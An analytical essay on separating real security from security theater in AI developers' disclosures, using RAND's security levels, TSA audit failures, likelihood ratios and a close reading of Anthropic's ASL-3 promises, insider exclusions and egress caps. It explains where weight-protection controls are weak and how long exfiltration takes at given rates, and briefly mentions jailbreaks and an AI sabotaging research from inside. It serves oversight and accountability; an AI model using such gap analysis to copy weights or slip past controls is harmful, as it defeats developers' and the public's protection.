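# Telling effective security from security theater in AI developers' disclosures

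## Model weights, their likely attackers and the meaning of security theater

Companies that build advanced AI models publish statements about how they protect those models from thieves and from misuse by their own staff. These statements appear in safety policies, reports accompanying new models and web pages for business customers. The companies keep private almost all the evidence of whether the protections work. Some of that secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of a defense also helps attackers, but it leaves regulators, customers and journalists to judge from incomplete information. They may trust security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer but do little or nothing to reduce the risk.

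Most of these statements concern a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. In a large model they fill a file of several terabytes. Running a model costs little compared with training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organization RAND (2024), cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It estimated the cost of running a finished model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

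A developer limits misuse of its model mainly from its own servers, where software screens requests and answers, staff look for suspicious patterns, and the company can close accounts. A stolen copy runs on the thief's machines without these controls. It still refuses dangerous requests because it was trained to, but anyone who holds the weights can remove that behavior with further training. The developer cannot recall the copy or switch it off. According to RAND, besides the weights, the thief needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which the weights themselves may reveal.

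Weight theft is the unauthorized copying of weights out of the developer's or its cloud provider's systems. Insider misuse is the harmful use of legitimate access by an employee, a contractor or a supplier's staff member. The two overlap when someone authorized to work on the weights copies them to a drive and sells them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of the know-how behind AI models, treats an insider's transfer of secrets to an outsider as unauthorized even when the insider's own access was legitimate, and the same reasoning fits weights.

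But much insider misuse doesn't involve moving files. An engineer could plan a cyberattack using an internal version of the model that lacks the usual refusals, or could read customers' conversations out of curiosity or for money. A limit on how fast data leaves the data center wouldn't detect either. RAND's 2024 study covered only theft, copying and imitation of weights, so even a perfect score on its scale would show little about a developer's protection against this kind of misuse.

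### Five classes of attacker, five Security Levels

A defense that stops a hobbyist may not slow down an intelligence agency, so a claim to be "secure" means little unless it specifies the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind them. It defined five Security Levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each class. The levels are cumulative, so an SL3 system also has everything RAND lists for SL1 and SL2.

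| Attacker class | Rough resources | Example of an attacker | Level that should stop it | Example of a measure at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | SL1 | Multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone | SL2 | Weights sit only on servers, never on laptops |
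| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | A criminal hacking group, or a disgruntled employee | SL3 | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with the help of a state | A foreign intelligence agency | SL4 | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave |
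| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | SL5 | Weights sit on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

The definitions are cautious. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" most or all of the attacks in their class, while an SL5 system is one that somebody "could plausibly" claim meets that standard. In mid-2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. SL2 excludes insiders entirely, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

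For each level it defines, RAND lists the measures it considers the minimum, as benchmarks that are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". There is no SL3 certificate, so a developer that says it meets SL3 is reporting a judgment, its own or a consultant's, about how its systems compare with the list and whether they would hold against ten skilled criminals. The judgment gets harder toward the top of the scale, where RAND's own experts disagreed. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against the most capable states, while others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to them.

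A developer can also have most of the measures on a list in place and still be easy to steal from. RAND catalogued 38 methods of attack in nine categories, from stolen passwords to bribery and tampered hardware, and many of them are separate routes to the same file. In one of its examples, a thief takes a second, less secure copy of the weights, however well the main copy is protected. Another example is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Heavy spending on one category doesn't close a gap in another, so a developer's description of an impressive measure is relevant to only one route.

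### Whether a control would work, and whether it did

A control is any measure that should prevent, detect or limit a breach. If a shop keeps its most expensive goods in a back room, the lock on the door is a preventive control because it should keep thieves out. The weekly stock count is a detective control because it should reveal a loss afterwards. Discovering the theft of goods late still has some value, since the police may recover them. Discovering the theft of weights late has much less, because the copying can't be undone. A detective control over weights is therefore useful mostly when the alarm sounds while the transfer is still running and somebody is there to stop it.

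Design effectiveness is whether a control would stop the attack in question if it worked as described. A strong lock beside a plasterboard wall fails on design, no matter how careful the staff are. Operating effectiveness is whether the control was applied consistently over time, for example whether staff locked every door, including the loading door, every night this year. If they prop the loading door open on delivery days, thieves can get in even if the design is good.

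Security at US airports recently failed in operation despite a sound design. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees airport security, has screening rules for workers who hold badges. Newhouse (2026) reported in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* that auditors found the TSA had not enforced these rules at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months despite security notices that disqualified them. An outsider who had read only the rules would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

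The checks on a control can themselves be weak. John Roth, then inspector general (the internal watchdog) of the Department of Homeland Security, to which TSA belongs, gave a US Senate subcommittee an example from the same system in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* (Roth, 2015). He testified that at larger airports, TSA's inspectors might look at as few as one percent of workers' applications. They generally worked from photocopies, which can hide the security features that distinguish a real identity document from a forged one. An annual report could have truthfully mentioned these inspections, even though they were unlikely to catch much.

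### Security theater and its partial defense

The phrase "security theater" comes from the American security technologist Bruce Schneier. He wrote in *Beyond Fear* (2003) that some countermeasures "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality". The etymologist Barry Popik reproduces the passage in *Security Theater*, along with later uses of the phrase. In one from July 2007, Kip Hawley, then head of the US Transportation Security Administration, applied it to the confiscation of passengers' cigarette lighters.

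Schneier has defined security theater in two ways that don't always cover the same cases. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defines it by purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". *Beyond Security Theater* defines it by effect, as measures that make people feel more secure without improving security, such as the photo ID checks that have spread through office buildings. The definition by effect is more useful for judging a company from outside, because outsiders can rarely find out what a security team intended, and a control can be useless even if its designers sincerely believed in it.

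The 2007 essay partly defends security theater. Schneier had visited a maternity ward where every baby wore an ankle bracelet that set off an alarm at the doors. About 233 infants had been abducted in the United States over 22 years, with some four million births a year, so the risk was roughly one in 375,000, compared with one in 145 for infant mortality. Schneier concluded that the bracelets existed mainly to calm the mothers, and he approved because their fear exceeded the danger and a cheap device brought the two closer together. Tamper-resistant packaging on medicines did the same after the poisonings of the 1980s, even though a syringe can pierce the seal. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, a CNET article from April 2008, went further. It criticized Schneier for too often treating theater as simply bad, and argued that many people would never have boarded a plane without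 the checkpoints, whether or not the checkpoints stopped hijackers.

Schneier defends security theater only where people feel less safe than they are. If they already feel safe enough, or too safe, more reassurance pushes them further from the truth, and Schneier thought politicians and corporations usually used theater this way. In the maternity ward, anyone could look up the abduction rate and see whether parents were too worried or not worried enough. Nobody outside an AI developer has a comparable figure for weight theft. A regulator deciding whether a company should hold a dangerous model, or a customer deciding whether to trust it, needs an accurate belief, and a merely calming one may be worse than none. Some of theater's benefit goes to the hospital rather than the parents. Schneier notes that it can protect the hospital in court, because juries respond to feelings as well as facts.

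### The airport tests of 2015

Airport screening became the standard example of security theater, and it is also one of the few highly visible controls whose test results have leaked. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported for ABC News that undercover testers carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off the metal detector, but the screeners who then patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

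Those numbers came from officials familiar with a classified report, and some details are unsettled. ABC News reported tests at dozens of airports, but Roth mentioned eight in his testimony that September. ABC News also said the testers were "Red Teams", specialists who imitate an attacker. Roth told the senators they were ordinary auditors without special knowledge or training, and Zenko, in *How Not to Red Team*, links the leaked figure to those auditors.

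Training matters here because TSA had attributed earlier failures to its testers' expertise. In 2013 its administrator, John Pistole, described the agency's own testers as "super terrorists" who knew the screening procedures exactly and could hide things that no real terrorist could. TSA could not say the same of a team of auditors. Roth could not give figures in public, but he said the results were consistent across every airport and attributed the failures to equipment, procedures and human error. He said the auditors "found layers of security simply missing".

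Roth later told a House subcommittee that TSA's own covert tests had already produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. So TSA knew roughly how well the checkpoints worked, but passengers did not. No one could have inferred it from TSA's spending either. Fishel and colleagues report that TSA had spent $540 million on checked-baggage screening equipment and $11 million on training since a 2009 review, but a later review found no noticeable improvement.

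Public exposure did not resolve the problem either. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported a new round of tests with a failure rate above one half. When asked whether the rate was 80 percent, their source said they were "in the ballpark". GAO's *Aviation Security*, the public version of a classified 2019 report by the US Congress's audit office, credits TSA with better testing but calls on it to address the weaknesses that the tests find. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that after another classified round of tests, the Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, testified that all the recommendations had been carried out. In March 2026 the inspector general wrote that his office had received no written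 or oral evidence of this.

### When imperfect security still deters

A control can fail often and still be worth having. In *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*, Schneier (2015) repeated an argument from 2008 that screeners do not need to find every gun, because anyone they catch faces the police and possibly prison. A decent chance of being caught is enough to make a plotter choose another plan. The argument no longer holds at a 95 percent failure rate, because a plotter can count on getting through.

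How far this applies to weights depends on who is stealing them. An employee who copies a file could lose a career and be prosecuted, so even a moderate chance of detection may be a deterrent. A foreign intelligence service working over the internet from its own territory risks very little and can try again by another route. Suppose a defense stops nine attempts in ten, which would be excellent by airport standards. If the attacker loses nothing by failing and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and one is enough to steal the weights. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4-class operations a year, though not all against one company.

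### Weighing evidence with likelihood ratios

The airport passengers saw uniforms, scanners and queues, but they would have seen the same things at a checkpoint that worked. They therefore learned almost nothing about whether theirs did. Likewise, an AI developer's disclosure is evidence of effective security only if a developer with effective security is more likely to make it than one without. Effectiveness must be judged against a stated class of attacker, since a company may be well protected against OC2 and helpless against OC4.

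The likelihood ratio puts a number on the difference. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the protection works, divided by the chance of seeing it if the protection does not. Multiplying it by the odds that a reader held before gives the odds that the reader should hold afterwards:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if effective ÷ chance of the evidence if ineffective)

In a hypothetical group of 200 developers, 100 have effective security and 100 do not, so a developer picked at random has a 50 percent chance of being effective. Suppose that 95 of the effective developers hold a certain security certificate, and so do 80 of the ineffective ones, because it is awarded mostly for good paperwork. Of the 175 holders, 95 are effective. Learning that a developer holds the certificate therefore raises the reader's estimate from 50 percent to only 54 percent (a likelihood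 ratio of about 1.2).

Now suppose that all 200 developers undergo a realistic attack test, and that 80 of the effective ones and 20 of the ineffective ones pass, a ratio of 4. The probability that a developer is effective rises from 50 percent to 80 percent if it passes. Effective developers pass this test less often than they obtain the certificate, but passing is still far better evidence because ineffective developers seldom pass.

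In the same figures, lacking the certificate is stronger evidence than having it. Only 5 of the 25 developers without one are effective, so a developer known to lack it has a 20 percent chance of being effective. The absence of a weak credential can therefore be a useful warning, even if holding it is almost no evidence of effective security.

Selective publication makes a passed test weaker evidence of effective security. If a developer commissions five independent attack tests and announces only that it passed one, a developer with ineffective security has a 67 percent chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.8⁵), and one with effective security is almost certain to. The announcement then supports only about a 60 percent probability that the developer's security is effective, whereas passing a single test whose result would be published either way supports 80 percent. A reader who doesn't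 know how many tests there were can't tell which figure applies.

The absence of reported thefts is weak evidence of good security for a similar reason. An outsider would expect it from a secure developer, but also from one that had lost its weights to a competent spy. Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a company may be hacked without the public hearing about it, and many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

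Nobody has measured these rates for AI developers, so the method will not produce a trustworthy percentage for any real company. It is more useful for ranking evidence and for making sure readers ask how a badly protected developer could have produced the same document. The result also depends on the reader's starting estimate. Someone who gives a developer a 10 percent chance of having effective security should end at about 31 percent after the attack test that took the even-handed reader to 80 percent. Even 10 percent may be generous for a claim to withstand the most capable states, since RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could back up such a claim.

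## How to take a published security claim apart

A developer makes its main security promises in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties protections to what its models can do. It then reports on how it has carried out the policy, usually in other documents. These texts are long, and the words that determine how much a promise covers may be in a footnote.

Before asking whether a claim is true, a reader needs to know what would make it false. No outsider could disprove "We protect our models with industry-leading security." To make a claim checkable, a company has to state eight things: the asset being protected, the attackers it is protected against, the control used, the share of systems the control covers, any exceptions, how the control was tested, the date, and what happens if the company misses the promise.

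Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes a good test case because it keeps old versions of its policy online and logs the changes. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The promise is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company carried it out. Together they give these answers on security:

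| Part of the claim | Question | Anthropic's answer in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What does the company protect? | Model weights |
| Attackers | Who should fail to get them? | "Most attackers", with lists of those included and excluded |
| Control | What should stop them? | More than 100 new measures, four of them described in some detail |
| Share of systems | Where does the control apply? | No figures; cloud partners "must implement equivalent security controls" |
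| Exceptions | Where does it not apply? | Exceptions and bypasses exist; no number or description |
| Test | Who tried to break it, and what happened? | Outside audits and simulated attacks; no results beyond "important suggestions" |
| Date | When was the claim true? | May 2025, with some controls still "preliminary" |
| Consequence | What if the company falls short? | It will "act promptly to reduce interim risk" until the protections are in place |

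This standard does not cover an employee who misuses the model without copying it. Anthropic's separate standard for use of the model also applies to its own staff.

Anthropic makes some of its security claims more firmly than others. It wrote that any employee who needs access to the weights must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. A single employee who reached the weights alone would prove that false. Anthropic called its limits on data leaving the secure systems "preliminary" and expected that "over time" they would become tight enough to make it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed. The main benefit of these limits was therefore still a forecast in May 2025, but the summary at the front of Anthropic's report lists them without the word "preliminary".

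The most exact figure in the security half of the report is the 5.2 percent of employees who worked in "security and security-adjacent roles", just inside the 5 to 10 percent that the standard anticipated. Like the money TSA spent on baggage scanners, it measures effort. It doesn't show how hard the weights are to steal, or how many of those employees were in security-adjacent roles rather than security itself.

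Anthropic reported that outside auditors had examined the initial design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements, which is modest evidence of design effectiveness. Anthropic also hires penetration testers to check that the controls work in practice, but it published none of their findings, so the report offers almost no evidence of operating effectiveness. Among its next steps the company listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Any large company has some exceptions, but one exempt server that holds the weights would matter far more than a few exempt laptops in the sales department, and the reader doesn't know which kind these are.

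An omission from a security disclosure is stronger evidence of a problem if the company would have reported good news. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still displays an October 2024 list of 17 kinds of security measure planned for ASL-3, including regular sweeps of its premises for surveillance devices. The 2025 report doesn't mention the sweeps, but this means little because Anthropic warned that the report left out some controls. The missing test results are stronger evidence. If testers had tried for a month to reach the weights and failed, a company could say so without revealing anything about its defenses, and would have a strong commercial reason to. Some companies may withhold such results on principle, so their absence is a warning sign but doesn't prove failure.

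### The footnote on "sophisticated" insiders

Anthropic's test for ASL-3 security is whether its measures make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and the company evaluates this itself. Anthropic explicitly stated in its report that it believed it met the matching standard for misuse by customers. It made no such statement in the security half of the report, although releasing the model under ASL-3 implies the same belief.

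The attackers in scope are criminal hackers, hacktivists, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programs that attack broadly without singling the company out. Anthropic excludes state programs that specifically target it and roughly ten non-state groups that have a state's resources and can build new attacks from zero-days (software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about). In RAND's terms, the standard therefore aims to stop attackers up to about OC3, but not OC4.

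A footnote narrows the entry on employees. In it, Anthropic promises "robust controls" against "basic" insiders and places "sophisticated" insiders out of scope. It distinguishes the two by access rather than skill. A sophisticated insider has standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can ask for temporary access, and every other insider is basic. By this definition, an expert hacker in the marketing department is basic, while an engineer who looks after the servers is sophisticated even with no hacking experience. The standard therefore leaves out the employees with the most opportunity to steal the weights.

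RAND's SL3 is meant to stop a disgruntled employee with real access, but ASL-3 includes no commitment to do so. The two are easy to confuse because they have similar names and both are meant to stop skilled criminals.

The exclusion was new when Anthropic released Opus 4. Until May 14, 2025, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision to a footnote and gave its reasons in the policy's change log. One danger that triggers ASL-3 is that many people with basic scientific training could get help with biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the model's safeguards) than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal the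 weights added little to the risk. For the other trigger, AI that could automate research, the company worried mainly about the AI system sabotaging its work from inside.

This reasoning holds if a thief keeps the weights or sells them to one careful buyer, but fails if the thief posts them online, because a single theft would then give everyone access to a copy without safeguards. The number of potential thieves affects how likely a public leak is, but not how bad it would be.

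The exclusion also fits poorly with the rest of the standard. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, and if that account has access to the weights, they can do whatever its owner could. Anthropic's list of attack routes also includes coercing employees. If a gang blackmailed an engineer, the policy would cover the gang but not the engineer, and it doesn't specify whether the attack as a whole is covered. In practice, a company that could stop the gang would already have many of the controls it needs against the engineer. Someone who read only the policy's opening summary would not suspect the exclusion, because Anthropic describes the goal there as protection against "non-state attackers", which includes an employee stealing for money.

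### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

A public argument about the definition began in November 2025. Anthropic runs its models largely on computers owned by Amazon, Google and, since that month, Microsoft, all of which build their own AI models. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that this arrangement breached Anthropic's policy (Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*).

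Habryka started from Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage teams, which has no exemption for teams at the companies that host the weights. Claude is available in so many of those companies' cloud regions that the weights must sit in many ordinary data centers. If a senior executive at one of the hosts ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. Anthropic had published a paper on the measures needed to prevent this, most of which were not yet standard in data centers. Habryka concluded that the promise's exemption for about ten very capable groups did not apply, because the theft would need no zero-days and more than ten organizations can hack as well as Amazon or Google.

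He thought such a theft was unlikely, with around a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would find an attempt worth the risk in the following year. He complained that Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attacker but, in his view, did not have it.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it ran its models and had made no exceptions for the cloud companies. He could not discuss particular partnerships. His reply settles whether Anthropic applies the same standard everywhere, but not whether that standard would hold against the cloud company that owns the data center. Habryka says he asked Clinton this directly, and Clinton answered that the May amendment on sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern.

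Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the amendment put the scenario out of scope. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorized access, whoever employs them, and cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency that seemed to support him. He argued that people with authorized access are hard to defend against wherever they work, and that a company has its own reasons to keep their number small. He was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and thought that stopping opportunistic theft was enough to guard against them. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners.

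Habryka objected that this reading would excuse Anthropic from defending against 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at the partners had authorized access to the weights. He then explained that he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves. He said that even after asking around, he wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights".

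What Anthropic has promised depends on how one reads the footnote. Read literally, and with cloud staff counted as insiders, it excludes data-center managers who can log in to the machines. On Karnofsky's reading, it excludes only people with permission to use the weights. The managers have no such permission, so they count as ordinary attackers, and Anthropic has promised to be highly protected against a team of them. Karnofsky guessed that such a team would find the weights quite difficult to copy, but said he was not personally confident of it.

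Habryka has the better case on the wording. The policy's list of attackers refers to "internal employees", and Anthropic's report covers partners under a separate heading, which requires them to have "insider threat protections". On the facts, neither side had proof. Another reader pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its staff cannot access customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps that undermined the claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating such protections. Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on who is right about that, and no public evidence shows how well the machines holding its weights would resist an attack by their owners.

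Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it removed the list of attackers and the footnote. The current text uses "insiders" several times without defining it.

### From commitments to public goals

Anthropic's 2025 policy opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to reinforce what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own. Its plans for improvement now appear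 in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents are "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the danger depends on every developer. If a careful company paused to build better defenses while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. This is a reason to doubt that the old promise was wise, but it doesn't make the new promise as strong as the old one.

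Anthropic's security promise has weakened most against the strongest attackers. In 2025, the company required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect weights against state-level attackers, for any model that could dramatically speed up AI development. Its 2026 policy instead recommends that the industry adopt protection "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at a similar threshold. Anthropic's own plans for that point include completing ambitious security research projects, keeping thorough records of its AI development and using AI to search those records for threats. In its roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says its systems could plausibly reach this level of capability as soon as early 2027.

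Anthropic still makes some firm commitments. It says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and that it will either keep to the practices described in its regular Risk Reports or report noteworthy departures. It also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over all competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Both conditions depend on Anthropic's own judgment of what its competitors are doing. The company adds in the roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

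The old commitment was weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic never specified in that policy what ASL-4 security would consist of. Missing a target also didn't necessarily have consequences. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months. To its credit, the company disclosed the lapse voluntarily, but the answer to the eighth question on the list is disappointing, because the company relaxed the rule after missing it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) expects this to continue. If a model technically crosses one of a developer's risk thresholds but seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it.

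Unlike a grand commitment, a dated goal lets outsiders know when its deadline has passed. The goal on isolated networks shows how much they can learn from that.

### The isolated-network goal

Anthropic set out to learn what working on isolated networks would involve. Network isolation is one of the measures RAND lists for SL5. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of former roadmap entries, preserves the wording as the project developed.

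In February 2026, one of several candidates for "moonshot" research was a very small-scale simulation of Anthropic's main work under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and "commensurate physical security controls". In April, Anthropic chose it and set a May 15 deadline for a first phase, an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

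On May 5, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to September 30 and assigned the staff to a broader effort to strengthen its existing security. It added that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" in the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. That admission is more useful than the new date because it means the company did not expect its most important models to have this protection when it might matter most.

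On October 19 Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had built prototype environments, run work in them to see how much they would reduce productivity, inventoried controls, and begun to put some of those controls into production. It planned to run some models for users in isolated environments "in the near future". But it "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls, in favor of other work".

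Whether this counts as success depends on which sentence of the goal a reader uses to judge it. The deadline applied to the inventory and the analysis, and Anthropic produced the inventory and at least explored the costs and the slowest changes. But it largely left out the physical controls included in the project's description. Those controls matter because an isolated network blocks attacks over the internet, which leaves an intruder or employee in the building as the obvious remaining route. The archive lists the goal as "Completed", without "broadly", so someone who checked only the status would miss the gap.

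On the same day, Anthropic added physical security of data centers to its broader security goal, due July 1, 2027. The goal is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. In the same entry, Anthropic writes that security is "about the strength of the weakest link". If so, a company could complete nine of ten improvements and meet its goal, but still have its model weights stolen because it hadn't made the tenth.

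Anthropic can write more precise goals than the isolated-network one. Another goal required its internal team to match or beat outside bounty hunters at defeating the filters on its models. In October, Anthropic reported that the team had matched or beaten the best outside entry in all 24 comparisons. The filters are unrelated to weight theft, but that goal specified whom to compare against and how to measure success, which the isolated-network goal did not.

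### Ten controls and six hidden caveats

Anthropic's fullest recent account of how it protects its weights is an appendix to the 186-page Risk Report that it published in August 2026. A security blogger summarized the appendix in a post titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It names ten controls:

- limits on outgoing data
- two-party approval for access to the weights
- a list of approved programs, with all others blocked
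- hardware security keys
- authorization of devices
- restrictions on where in the cloud data may be stored
- hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts
- division of the network into separate segments
- central monitoring for unusual activity
- rejection of sensitive operations that come from unapproved locations

The scope is much the same as in 2025. The protections target cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and exclude sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of zero-days. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop such states. It expected stopping them to get harder, partly because it was adding computing power from providers whose security varied. Theft was also becoming more attractive as other ways of extracting a model's abilities closed.

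Anthropic redacted a caveat for six of the ten controls and didn't say which six, which makes the list much less useful. Readers knew in 2025 that the limits on outgoing data were preliminary, but in 2026 they can't tell whether that is still true, because it might be one of the redacted caveats. Suppose a reader is relying on two controls, the data limits and two-party approval. If the caveats were assigned at random, the chance that neither control had one would be 13 percent (4/10 × 3/9). The caveats are unlikely to be random, though, and they may be trivial.

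Even so, revealing that they exist counts in the company's favor. A developer interested only in appearances could have listed the ten controls and stopped. It would also have had little reason to make Anthropic's admission about state attackers. Both disclosures make it more likely that Anthropic is honest about its security, but they don't show whether the security is good.

### What secrecy can justify

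Anthropic lists four reasons for redacting a Risk Report (legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy) and says there may be others. In an April 2026 report on one of its models, the company said it withholds proprietary information when the benefit to the public would not justify disclosure. Anthropic redacted even the title of one appendix from the contents list of its February 2026 Risk Report.

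The strongest argument for keeping security details secret is public safety. A thief who knows which server is exempt from the data limits will start there. An old principle of cryptography seems to support disclosure, however. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured a full description of it, as long as the key stayed secret. Users can change a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a whole system may take years. A defense that works only while outsiders don't understand it can fail if an employee leaves for a competitor.

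The two arguments apply to different facts. Kerckhoffs's principle covers the design, and Anthropic mostly follows it there. It has disclosed that it uses two-party approval and data limits, and it announced in the 2024 plan on its policy page that it would plant fake model weights to catch intruders. Publishing that plan may help, since a thief can no longer be sure that any weights he finds are real. The location of the fakes is more like a key and must stay secret.

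An unrepaired weakness is also like a key, because keeping it secret protects the company for a while and the company can "change" it by fixing the problem. That justifies hiding the weakness only until it is fixed, so Anthropic could publish the six caveats once it has dealt with them. It doesn't justify hiding facts that wouldn't show a thief how to get in, such as the percentage of weight-holding machines that are subject to the data limits, the number of exceptions older than 90 days, or the date of the last attack test and whether the testers reached the weights. A bad figure might encourage attackers in general, but it would also be the figure that customers and regulators most need.

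Commercial secrecy is harder for an outsider to assess, because a redaction could hide either a trade secret or something embarrassing. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, though it warns that many of the justifications will be "very high-level". Only someone who has seen the hidden text could judge whether the justifications are fair. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of the redactions only when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The company's leaders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees it, decide whether the redactions are significant. The trust can also request an outside review at any time, but Zvi noted that it had not done so for the August report.

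Anthropic's employees can also check the public version by comparing it with the full one, and can object if it misleads. In July 2026, a month before that report, the company reduced the number who must see the full text from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. It said some of the information was too sensitive to share more widely as the company grew. Restricting access is sound practice against insider threats, but it leaves fewer people who would notice a misleading redaction.

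## Controls against copying the weights

Limits on outgoing data are the easiest of Anthropic's ten listed controls to judge from outside, because their strength can mostly be calculated. These egress limits cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Unlike many stolen secrets, a large model is far too big to fit in an email. A model with a trillion parameters (the separate numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and the cap determines how long a thief needs to get that much data out.

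| Cap on outgoing data | Most that can leave in a day | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MB per second | 8.6 TB | 2.8 hours |
| 1 MB per second | 86 GB | 11.6 days |
| 10 kB per second | 0.86 GB | 3.2 years |

At the highest of these rates, a thief who started when the office emptied would finish the same evening, while at the lowest the model would be more than three years old by the time the copy was complete. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes leaks too fast for anyone to intervene, leaks over days or weeks that give a response team a chance, and leaks so slow that the model may be worthless by the end.

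In the middle range, a cap only delays the theft. The share of the weights that gets out is the transfer rate multiplied by the time until somebody stops the transfer, divided by the size of the file. At 1 MB per second, a team that takes two days to react loses 17 percent of a one-terabyte file, and a team that takes two weeks loses all of it. A published rate is therefore of little use without a response time. An intruder with an administrator's powers may also be able to change a cap that is only a software setting, which is a good reason for RAND to ask for a hardware cap at SL4.

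### Customers, exceptions and the real limit

A developer that sells access to its model has to set its cap on outgoing data high enough for the answers customers pay for. According to Rinberg and Karvonen's paper, traffic in and out of a provider's data centers is often hundreds of gigabytes a day. Its worked example uses 1,000 GB a day, an average of 11.6 MB per second. A single cap below that level would cut off customers, while a cap at that level would let a terabyte out every day. As the company gains customers, it has to raise the cap, which weakens the control.

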